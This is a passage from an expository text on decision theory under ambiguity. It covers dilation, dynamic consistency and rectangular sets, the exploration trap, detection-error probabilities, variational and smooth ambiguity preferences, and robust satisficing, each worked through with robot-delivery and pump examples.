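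Defenders reply that the side facing up is irrelevant only if the claim is exactly 50% likely to be true. If the claim is 90% likely, seeing it face up makes heads 90% likely. Someone who has no idea how likely the claim is also has no idea how much the observation matters, and the wide range represents this. Each member of the set also satisfies reflection. In the second row of the table, the later probabilities are 20% and 80%, which average to the original 50%. The sets after heads and after tails cover the same range, but they differ because a scenario that gives 20% after one result gives 80% after the other. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, add that people can rationally lose opinions by learning under a much broader class of theories, so dilation isn't unique to sets of probabilities.

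These replies are convincing about belief, since the first flip might affect the second. They help a maximin agent less, because it still refuses a ticket it would have bought a moment earlier. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, consider changing the update rule or allowing only sets that can't dilate. In the coin example, limiting the chance of two heads to between 20% and 30% would narrow the range after the first flip to between 40% and 60%. To prevent dilation altogether, the agent would have to choose one exact chance of two heads, which means assuming exactly how the second flip depends on the first.

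### Plans the agent later rejects

The agent with the ticket is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it rejects a plan it chose beforehand even though nothing unexpected has happened. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, show the same problem with one of Ellsberg's urns. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, with at least 15 of each. The agent chooses between a bet on "red or green" and a bet on "blue or green". Someone then draws a ball and reveals only whether it is green. If each bet pays 90 dollars and the agent can switch after the announcement, the decision tree looks like this:

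```
Before the draw
    red or green:   worst case $45
    blue or green:  worst case $60   <- chosen
      |
      +-- The ball is green: both bets win $90
      |
      +-- The ball is not green
              red or green:   worst case $36   <- chosen
              blue or green:  worst case $30
```

Before the draw, "blue or green" is the safer bet because it covers exactly 60 of the 90 balls. If the agent then learns that the ball isn't green, that bet wins only if the ball is blue, and there may be only 15 blue balls and 30 red ones. The agent now prefers "red or green", which has at least a 40% chance of winning.

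Switching can leave the agent strictly worse off. If switching costs 5 dollars, the agent still does it, because 31 is more than 30. It then has the bet it could have had from the start, minus 5 dollars.

One solution is to keep to the original plan, as the infra-Bayesian update rule does by tracking payoffs in branches the evidence has ruled out. Another is to change the set, as Epstein and Schneider do. They proved that an agent that satisfies the maximin axioms at every point, along with some standard conditions, is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates every member by Bayes' rule.

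Rectangularity made robust Markov decision processes easier to solve. Here, it means that any plausible probability for the next piece of news can be combined with any plausible probabilities for what comes after it. The original set for the urn doesn't have this property. The chance of green is between 1/6 and 1/2, and the chance of red if the ball isn't green is between 2/5 and 2/3, but the second chance rises with the first, because more green balls mean fewer blue ones.

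The smallest rectangular set that contains the original allows every combination. One of its scenarios has a 1/6 chance of green and a 2/3 chance of red if the draw is not green, so the overall chance of red is 5/6 × 2/3, or 5/9. Before the draw, the worst-case value of "blue or green" is therefore 40 dollars, compared with 45 for "red or green", so the agent picks "red or green" at the start and has no reason to switch later.

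Enlarging the set to make the agent dynamically consistent lowers the highest worst-case value before the draw from 60 dollars to 45. The enlarged set also includes a 5/9 chance of red, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the scenarios an agent believes possible from the set it uses to make choices, so the agent doesn't have to believe in the extra ones. But they acknowledge that the enlarged set reverses an intuitive preference, and that dynamic consistency is a questionable requirement in this example.

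The enlargement also depends on what the agent will learn and when. If the agent were instead told whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular.

Rectangularity has no drawback when the agent's doubts concern each step separately. Suppose a price goes up or down each day, and the chance of a rise is always between 40% and 60% but can change from day to day. The set is already rectangular, though the range is still 40% to 60% after a thousand days of records. A designer who expects the past to be informative can make each day's range depend on earlier results, for example by using the imprecise beta model. The agent can then learn and still be dynamically consistent.

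### The exploration trap

In these examples, the agent receives the evidence whatever it does. Often, though, an agent has to act to get evidence, and pessimism can keep it from taking the actions that would rule out the bad scenarios.

Suppose the farm's old pump is known to start on 60% of mornings. The new one would start on 80%, but nobody has tested it. A program chooses one pump each morning, using the imprecise beta model with a prior strength of 2. Since the new pump's worst-case chance of starting is 0, the program uses the old one. This gives it no data about the new pump, so it makes the same choice every morning. Four successes in a row would raise the new pump's worst-case chance to 4/6, enough for the program to switch, but it never tries the new pump. Over 1,000 mornings, it gets about 200 fewer starts than if it had always used the new one.

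This differs from belief inertia, because the program would learn quickly if it had any data. Planning ahead doesn't help either. Using the old pump every time guarantees an average of 600 starts, and any plan that includes a trial has a lower worst-case average because the new pump might never start. Even if the program knew that the new pump starts at least 50% of the time, it still wouldn't try it, since each trial could lose a tenth of a start on average without leading to any later gain.

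An expected-value maximizer that considered every rate equally likely would try the new pump. The first trial lowers its expected number of starts that morning by 0.1, but the new pump has a 40% chance of being better, in which case the agent gains an average of 0.2 starts on every later morning. An agent using minimax regret would also try the new pump, because it could miss out on 400 starts if it never did.

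A maximin agent does explore when that raises its worst-case value. In the earlier example with two levers, the agent tried one to find out which gave a reward, because it had no safe lever to fall back on and the information was useful in both scenarios. The pump program, by contrast, has a safe option and a scenario in which experimenting brings only losses.

Refusing to explore can be sensible. In the trap bandit, a single pull of the better arm could lose 1,000 in a risky world. But a failed pump loses one morning's water, so a designer could reasonably require a few trials. The maximin rule on its own treats the two cases alike, because an agent following it avoids a small worst-case loss as readily as a large one if the safe option avoids both.

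The five methods deal with the trap in different ways. Distributionally robust optimization usually relies on data that arrive regardless of the agent's decisions, as when an investor sees the returns of assets without owning them. Robust Markov decision processes usually start from a fixed batch of data and don't try to explore. If later data come only from the robust policy, the actions it avoids keep their wide ranges. A quantilizer doesn't try to explore either. It takes its actions from the base distribution and has no procedure for learning about hidden costs. A pessimistic Bayesian agent relies on its mentor to try actions that it wouldn't try itself. Infra-Bayesian bandit algorithms test promising actions because they are optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but this optimism doesn't help with doubts that the designer has placed inside a single hypothesis.

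## How the boundary can be justified or softened

Each of these methods leaves the designer a number to choose, such as a radius or a cap on prior strength. One objection is that nobody can choose it without already having the probabilities that the set was meant to do without:

1. A useful set has to leave some scenarios out, because a set that contains everything leads to paralysis.
2. The reason for leaving a scenario out is that it is too improbable.
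3. Calling a scenario too improbable is a judgment of probability.
4. Someone who can judge the probabilities of scenarios has a prior, and should use it to maximize expected value.

If this is right, a plausible set only hides a prior. The economist Christopher Sims takes a similar view in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, where he calls minimax methods appealing shortcuts that approximate decisions based on Savage's axioms but don't improve on them. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise a related worry about planners who test policies on many simulated futures and prefer those that do acceptably in most of them. One climate study they describe used 1,611 combinations of assumptions. If a policy does well in 80% of the combinations, that 80% looks very much like a probability, although the planners chose the method because they had no probabilities.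 Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the worry may be answerable.

The usual reply is that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because people may be able to make a coarse judgment when they can't make a precise one. The delivery robot's designers may be sure that the mountain road is icy on fewer than 4% of days without knowing whether the figure is 0.5% or 2%. To specify a prior, they would have to assign a probability to each of those values.

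Gilboa and Marinacci add that guessing a single probability isn't more rational than leaving it open. A smoker who finds estimates of his heart risk ranging from 25% to 53% could settle on one figure, but the choice would be arbitrary.

The reply justifies using a set, but not any particular boundary. Designers who can't tell 0.5% from 2% can't tell 5.9% from 6.1% either, yet the robot takes the slow road if the limit is 5.9% and stays in the depot if it is 6.1%.

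Designers can at least check whether a boundary commits them to something absurd. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, describe a check that goes back to I. J. Good. Under fairly general conditions, the maximin policy is also the best policy for a particular prior, called the worst-case prior, and designers can ask whether they find that prior believable. For a robot that assumes the chance of ice is at most 4%, the worst-case prior puts it at exactly 4%. Hansen and Sargent caution that this prior depends on the payoffs and doesn't represent anyone's confident beliefs. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* warns that it may also fit the data very poorly, and recommends considering only priors that fit the data exactly as well as a benchmark prior.

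### Scenarios that a test could not rule out

Step 2 of the objection is also open to question, because a designer can leave a scenario out for other reasons. For example, validation and conformal calibration set a radius by how well it works on held-out data.

Hansen, Sargent and their coauthors use a different standard, the detection-error probability. It measures how often a statistical test on the available data would confuse a scenario with the nominal model. The test picks whichever of the two makes the data more likely, and the detection-error probability is the average of its two error rates:

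$$p=\tfrac12\big[\Pr(\text{test picks the scenario}\mid\text{nominal model is true})+\Pr(\text{test picks the nominal model}\mid\text{scenario is true})\big]$$

A scenario's detection-error probability is how often a statistical test would choose wrongly between that scenario and the baseline model. It is 50% when the test does no better than a guess, and near zero when the data would almost always reveal which is true. The plausible set contains every scenario whose detection-error probability is at or above some level, such as 10%.

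Suppose a coin is fair under the nominal model and lands heads 40% of the time under the scenario. After 100 flips, the test picks the scenario if there are 44 heads or fewer. The test is wrong 13.6% of the time if the coin is fair and 17.9% of the time if it is biased, an average of about 16%. This is above 10%, so the biased coin belongs in the set at the 10% level. The table shows the full range of biases that belong in the set.

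| Flips | Level of 25% | Level of 10% | Level of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% to 57% | 37% to 63% | 34% to 66% |
| 1,000 | 48% to 52% | 46% to 54% | 45% to 55% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% to 50.7% | 48.7% to 51.3% | 48.4% to 51.6% |

Suppose a maximin agent can pay 40 dollars for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the coin lands heads. After 100 flips, it buys the ticket at a level of 25% but not at 10%. After 1,000 flips, it buys at all three levels. The choice of level is therefore a convention, but it matters less as data accumulate.

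The same method works for the robot. If its records show ice on one trip in 500, the nominal probability is 0.2%. An ice risk of 1% has a detection-error probability of about 10%, so setting the detection-error level at 10% limits the ice risk the robot considers to about 1%, and it takes the slow road.

Economists use the method to interpret numbers that otherwise make little sense. The returns on American stocks are so much higher than those on safe bonds that one standard model can explain the gap only if investors have a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50. Nothing in the way people buy insurance or spread their investments suggests a figure that high. In 2009, Barillas, Hansen and Sargent proposed that investors instead doubt their model of economic growth. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, gives a formula for cases where the doubt concerns the mean of a normally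 distributed quantity:

$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|w|\sqrt{T}}{2}\right)$$

Here *w* is the shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations, *T* is the number of observations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coefficient of 50 corresponds to fearing that consumption grows by 0.37% a quarter instead of 0.50%. With the 235 quarters of data used in the lecture, a test between these two growth rates would pick the wrong one about 3% of the time. So a small doubt has the same effect as extreme risk aversion, though an error of that size would usually be detectable in the data.

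The calculation also puts different models on a common scale. A detection-error probability of 10% corresponds to a coefficient of 34 if shocks to consumption are permanent, but 168 if consumption gradually returns to a trend. A designer who used the same coefficient in both models would assume very different amounts of doubt in each.

The method can't rule out differences that would not have shown up in the data. The ranges in the coin table assume that the bias is fixed. A coin that is fair for the first 100 flips and then always lands tails has a detection-error probability of 50% after 100 flips, the highest possible value. The designer has to rule it out with a separate judgment of plausibility. The objection therefore still has some force, but it now applies to which kinds of scenario to consider instead of how far each kind should extend. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*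 (2020) makes this division explicit. Its decision maker starts with a set of structured models and adds unstructured ones that are statistically close to them.

### Charging scenarios for their distance

With any of these methods, a scenario just inside the boundary counts in full and one just outside doesn't count at all. Variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, remove this edge. Every scenario is allowed, but each has a charge *c*(*P*) that makes it look less bad:

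$$\max_\pi\ \min_P\ \big\{\mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]+c(P)\big\}$$

Ordinary maximin is the special case in which the charge is zero inside the set and infinite outside. In multiplier preferences, the charge is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal model *P̂* times a penalty θ, and the lowest value has a simple form:

$$\min_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)\big\}=-\theta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[e^{-U(\pi)/\theta}\big]$$

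For a robot with a nominal ice risk of 0.2%, the formula gives these values:

| Penalty θ | Fast road | Slow road | Depot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 8 | 5.8 | 0 | Fast |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 0 | Fast |
| 500 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 0 | Slow |
| 100 | −371 | 5.7 | 0 | Slow |
| 10 | −928 | −32 | 0 | Stay |

As θ falls, the robot goes from reckless to sensible to idle, just as it did when the limit *u* rose. But the worst case now gives the two roads different chances of ice. At θ = 500, the chance is 1.5% on the fast road and only 0.24% on the slow one. Ice does ten times as much damage on the fast road, so an opponent choosing the worst case would accept a larger penalty to make ice more likely there.

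θ is harder to choose directly than *u*. A limit of 1% means something to a weather forecaster, while a penalty of 500 means nothing until someone works out its effects. It also depends on the units. If the designers restated the payoffs in cents instead of dollars, they would have to multiply θ by 100 to keep the robot's behavior the same. Hansen and Sargent note that the axioms behind variational preferences don't determine the charge either. Economists therefore often set θ through detection-error probabilities. QuantEcon also explains that, for a given plan, each penalty leads to the same worst scenario as some hard limit on the divergence.

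Nor does the divergence charge remove every edge. Like a Kullback-Leibler ball, it still excludes anything to which the nominal model gives zero probability.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) states that, in sequential problems, this kind of penalty is equivalent to maximizing expected exponential utility, a standard way to model dislike of risk. Doubt and dislike of risk therefore lead to the same choices, as with conditional value at risk.

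A simpler compromise is to average the nominal loss and the worst-case loss. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, study the rule

$$\min_x\Big\{(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[h(x,\xi)]+w\max_{Q\in C}\mathbb{E}_Q[h(x,\xi)]\Big\}$$

where the weight *w* is between 0 and 1. They show that this is the same as taking the worst case over a smaller set, in which every scenario has moved part of the way toward the nominal model. With equal weights, a nominal ice risk of 0.2% and a limit of 8%, the robot behaves as if the limit were 4.1% and takes the slow road. They also prove that, under mild conditions, some weight makes the estimate of the best achievable loss correct on average, but knowing that such a weight exists doesn't tell a designer what it is.

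### Weighing scenarios and sets

Smooth ambiguity, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, accepts the hidden-prior objection and makes the prior explicit. The agent has a probability μ for each scenario, but it passes each scenario's expected value through a function φ before averaging:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_P \mu(P)\,\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]\big)$$

If φ is concave, low values count for more than in an ordinary average. Suppose Ellsberg's unknown urn is equally likely to be 30% or 70% red. A 100-dollar bet on red is worth 30 or 70 dollars, and an ordinary average gives 50. If φ is the square root, the average of the two roots is 6.92, equivalent to a sure 47.9 dollars. The agent still prefers the known urn, but it would pay only about 2 dollars to switch, compared with 20 for a maximin agent whose set runs from 30% to 70%.

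Smooth ambiguity replaces the boundary with μ and φ. This is no easier for a designer without probabilities, who would still have to supply μ. But μ can represent what the agent believes and φ how much it dislikes uncertainty, while a plausible set mixes the two. Hill explains that this separation matters in public decisions such as climate policy, where experts should supply the facts and society or its representatives should supply the values. They can't divide the work this way if one set has to express both. Hill also reports the criticism that smooth ambiguity uses an attitude to uncertainty to represent how much evidence there is.

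Distributionally robust Markov decision processes need less than a full prior. The agent takes the worst case over distributions on transition models, so the designer can describe those distributions as roughly as the evidence allows. One version uses nested sets *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, each with a minimum probability λ*ᵢ* that it contains the true model. The last set has λ = 1, and λ₀ = 0. For a single decision, the worst case becomes a weighted average:

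$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i(\lambda_i-\lambda_{i-1})\min_{P\in C_i}\mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]$$

Suppose the robot's designers are at least 70% confident that the ice risk is no higher than 0.2%, at least 95% confident that it is no higher than 1%, and certain that it is no higher than 8%. The three limits then get weights of 70%, 25% and 5%.

| Option | Worst case at 0.2% | Worst case at 1% | Worst case at 8% | Weighted value |
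|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 8 | 0 | −70 | 2.1 |
| Slow road | 5.8 | 5 | −2 | 5.2 |
| Depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the 8% limit alone, the robot would have stayed in the depot. Now it takes the slow road, because the widest set has little weight. The confidence levels replace the boundary, and they are easier to choose in this case because they can be rough. The slow road is still the best choice for almost any other split of the remaining 30% between the two wider sets.

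Nested sets can also make caution depend on what is at stake. Hill describes a rule under which the agent uses only one of the sets for each decision, and a wider one when the stakes are higher:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in D(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_P[U(\pi)]$$

The function *D* picks the set. The idea is that a belief should influence an important decision only if the agent is very confident in it. The robot might rely on the 0.2% limit and take the fast road when it carries leaflets, but use the 1% limit and take the slow road when it carries an ordinary parcel. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number can therefore change this agent's choice, though it never changes an ordinary maximin agent's.

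The designer now has to supply a family of sets and a function, which is more work than choosing one number. But the work divides as Hill wants, because experts can supply the sets and the public or its representatives can choose how cautious to be. High stakes don't always make inaction safer, however. For an urgent delivery of medicine, a rule that switches to the 8% limit would keep the robot in the depot unless the designers had also counted the harm of not delivering.

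### Setting a target instead of a radius

Robust satisficing starts from the result that the agent needs. To satisfice is to look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Long, Sim and Zhou, in *Robust Satisficing*, have the designer set a target loss τ, and the agent then looks for the decision that exceeds it as slowly as possible as scenarios move away from the nominal model:

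$$\min_{x,\;k\ge0}\ k\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[h(x,\xi)]-\tau\ \le\ k\,d(P,\hat P)\quad\text{for every } P$$

Here *d* is a distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, and *k* is called the fragility. No scenario is left out, but the agent may miss the target by more in scenarios that are further away.

For the robot, the target is a minimum payoff, and the distance is the gap in percentage points between the ice risk and its nominal value of 0.2%. The fast road is worth 8 under the nominal model and loses 10 for each extra point of risk, while the slow road is worth 5.8 and loses 1. If the target is 5, both roads meet it under the nominal model, but the robot takes the slow road because its fragility is about 1, compared with about 10 for the fast road. It also takes the slow road for any other target above 0 and up to 5.8. If the target is 0, it stays in the depot, where the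 payoff never falls below the target.

With a target of 7, the robot takes the fast road, because no other option reaches 7 even under the nominal model. An ambitious target therefore has the same effect as a small radius.

Choosing a target is often easier than choosing a radius, because the designer may know what a delivery has to earn. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, point out that a radius is a distance between distributions, which is hard to relate to anything tangible. Designers commonly set the target a fixed percentage above the lowest loss achievable on the sample. If that loss is 100 and the designer allows 10% more, the target is 110.

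The guarantee also weakens gradually instead of ending at a boundary. The true expected loss is at most τ plus *k* times the distance between the nominal model and the truth. If the true ice risk is 2%, the robot with a target of 5 is guaranteed an average of about 3.2, and the slow road actually earns 4. But the robot can't calculate that guarantee without knowing how far off its estimate is. Li, Xu and Zhan bound that distance with the same kind of formula that sets a Wasserstein radius, and the bound shrinks just as slowly when there are many uncertain quantities.

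Early comparisons favored robust satisficing, which sets a performance target, over robust optimization, which sets a radius for the range of plausible scenarios. Long, Sim and Zhou reported that robust satisficing performed better on new data in portfolio and production-planning problems. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites a study on well-known data sets in which it generally outperformed robust optimization when cross-validation chose the target and the radius. Li, Xu and Zhan found that robust satisficing was less sensitive to tuning.

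More recent work suggests that much of the difference between the two methods comes from tuning. *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing* (Wang, Ran and colleagues, 2025) proves that they have the same family of solutions if both use the Wasserstein distance and the objective is convex. Each radius then has a matching target that leads to the same decision. In the paper's experiments, the methods still performed differently depending on how the researchers chose the parameter. For example, a designer who tests only a few radii and a few targets may pick targets that correspond to quite different radii from the ones tested.

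Matching robust satisficing to robust optimization also depends on what one holds fixed. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) compares the two methods for a seller who doesn't know how much buyers are willing to pay. For the same revenue target, robust satisficing corresponded to a larger radius than robust optimization and charged winning buyers less.

In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) extend the equivalence to sets built around the forecasts of any prediction program. They measure distance by the program's forecast error and use past errors to convert a radius into a reliability level, such as 90%. If only the objective is uncertain and some regularity conditions hold, each reliability level has a matching target, and the fragility equals the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the radius grows. For example, the worst-case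 value of the robot's slow road falls from 5 to 2 as the limit rises from 1% to 4%, or by 1 for each percentage point.

The performance given up per unit of extra reliability is the fragility divided by the density of past errors near the current radius. If few past errors were about that size, the radius has to grow a lot to cover another 1% of cases, so more performance is lost. Zhao and colleagues also tested their approach on a simulated problem of choosing which items to pack. It did 23% to 98% better than two robust methods that build their sets from similar past cases, and nearly as well as simply trusting the forecast. That test compares ways of building a set, so it doesn't show whether people are better at choosing targets than radii. But the conversion lets a designer who has picked a target see what reliability it implies, and change the target if that reliability looks too low.
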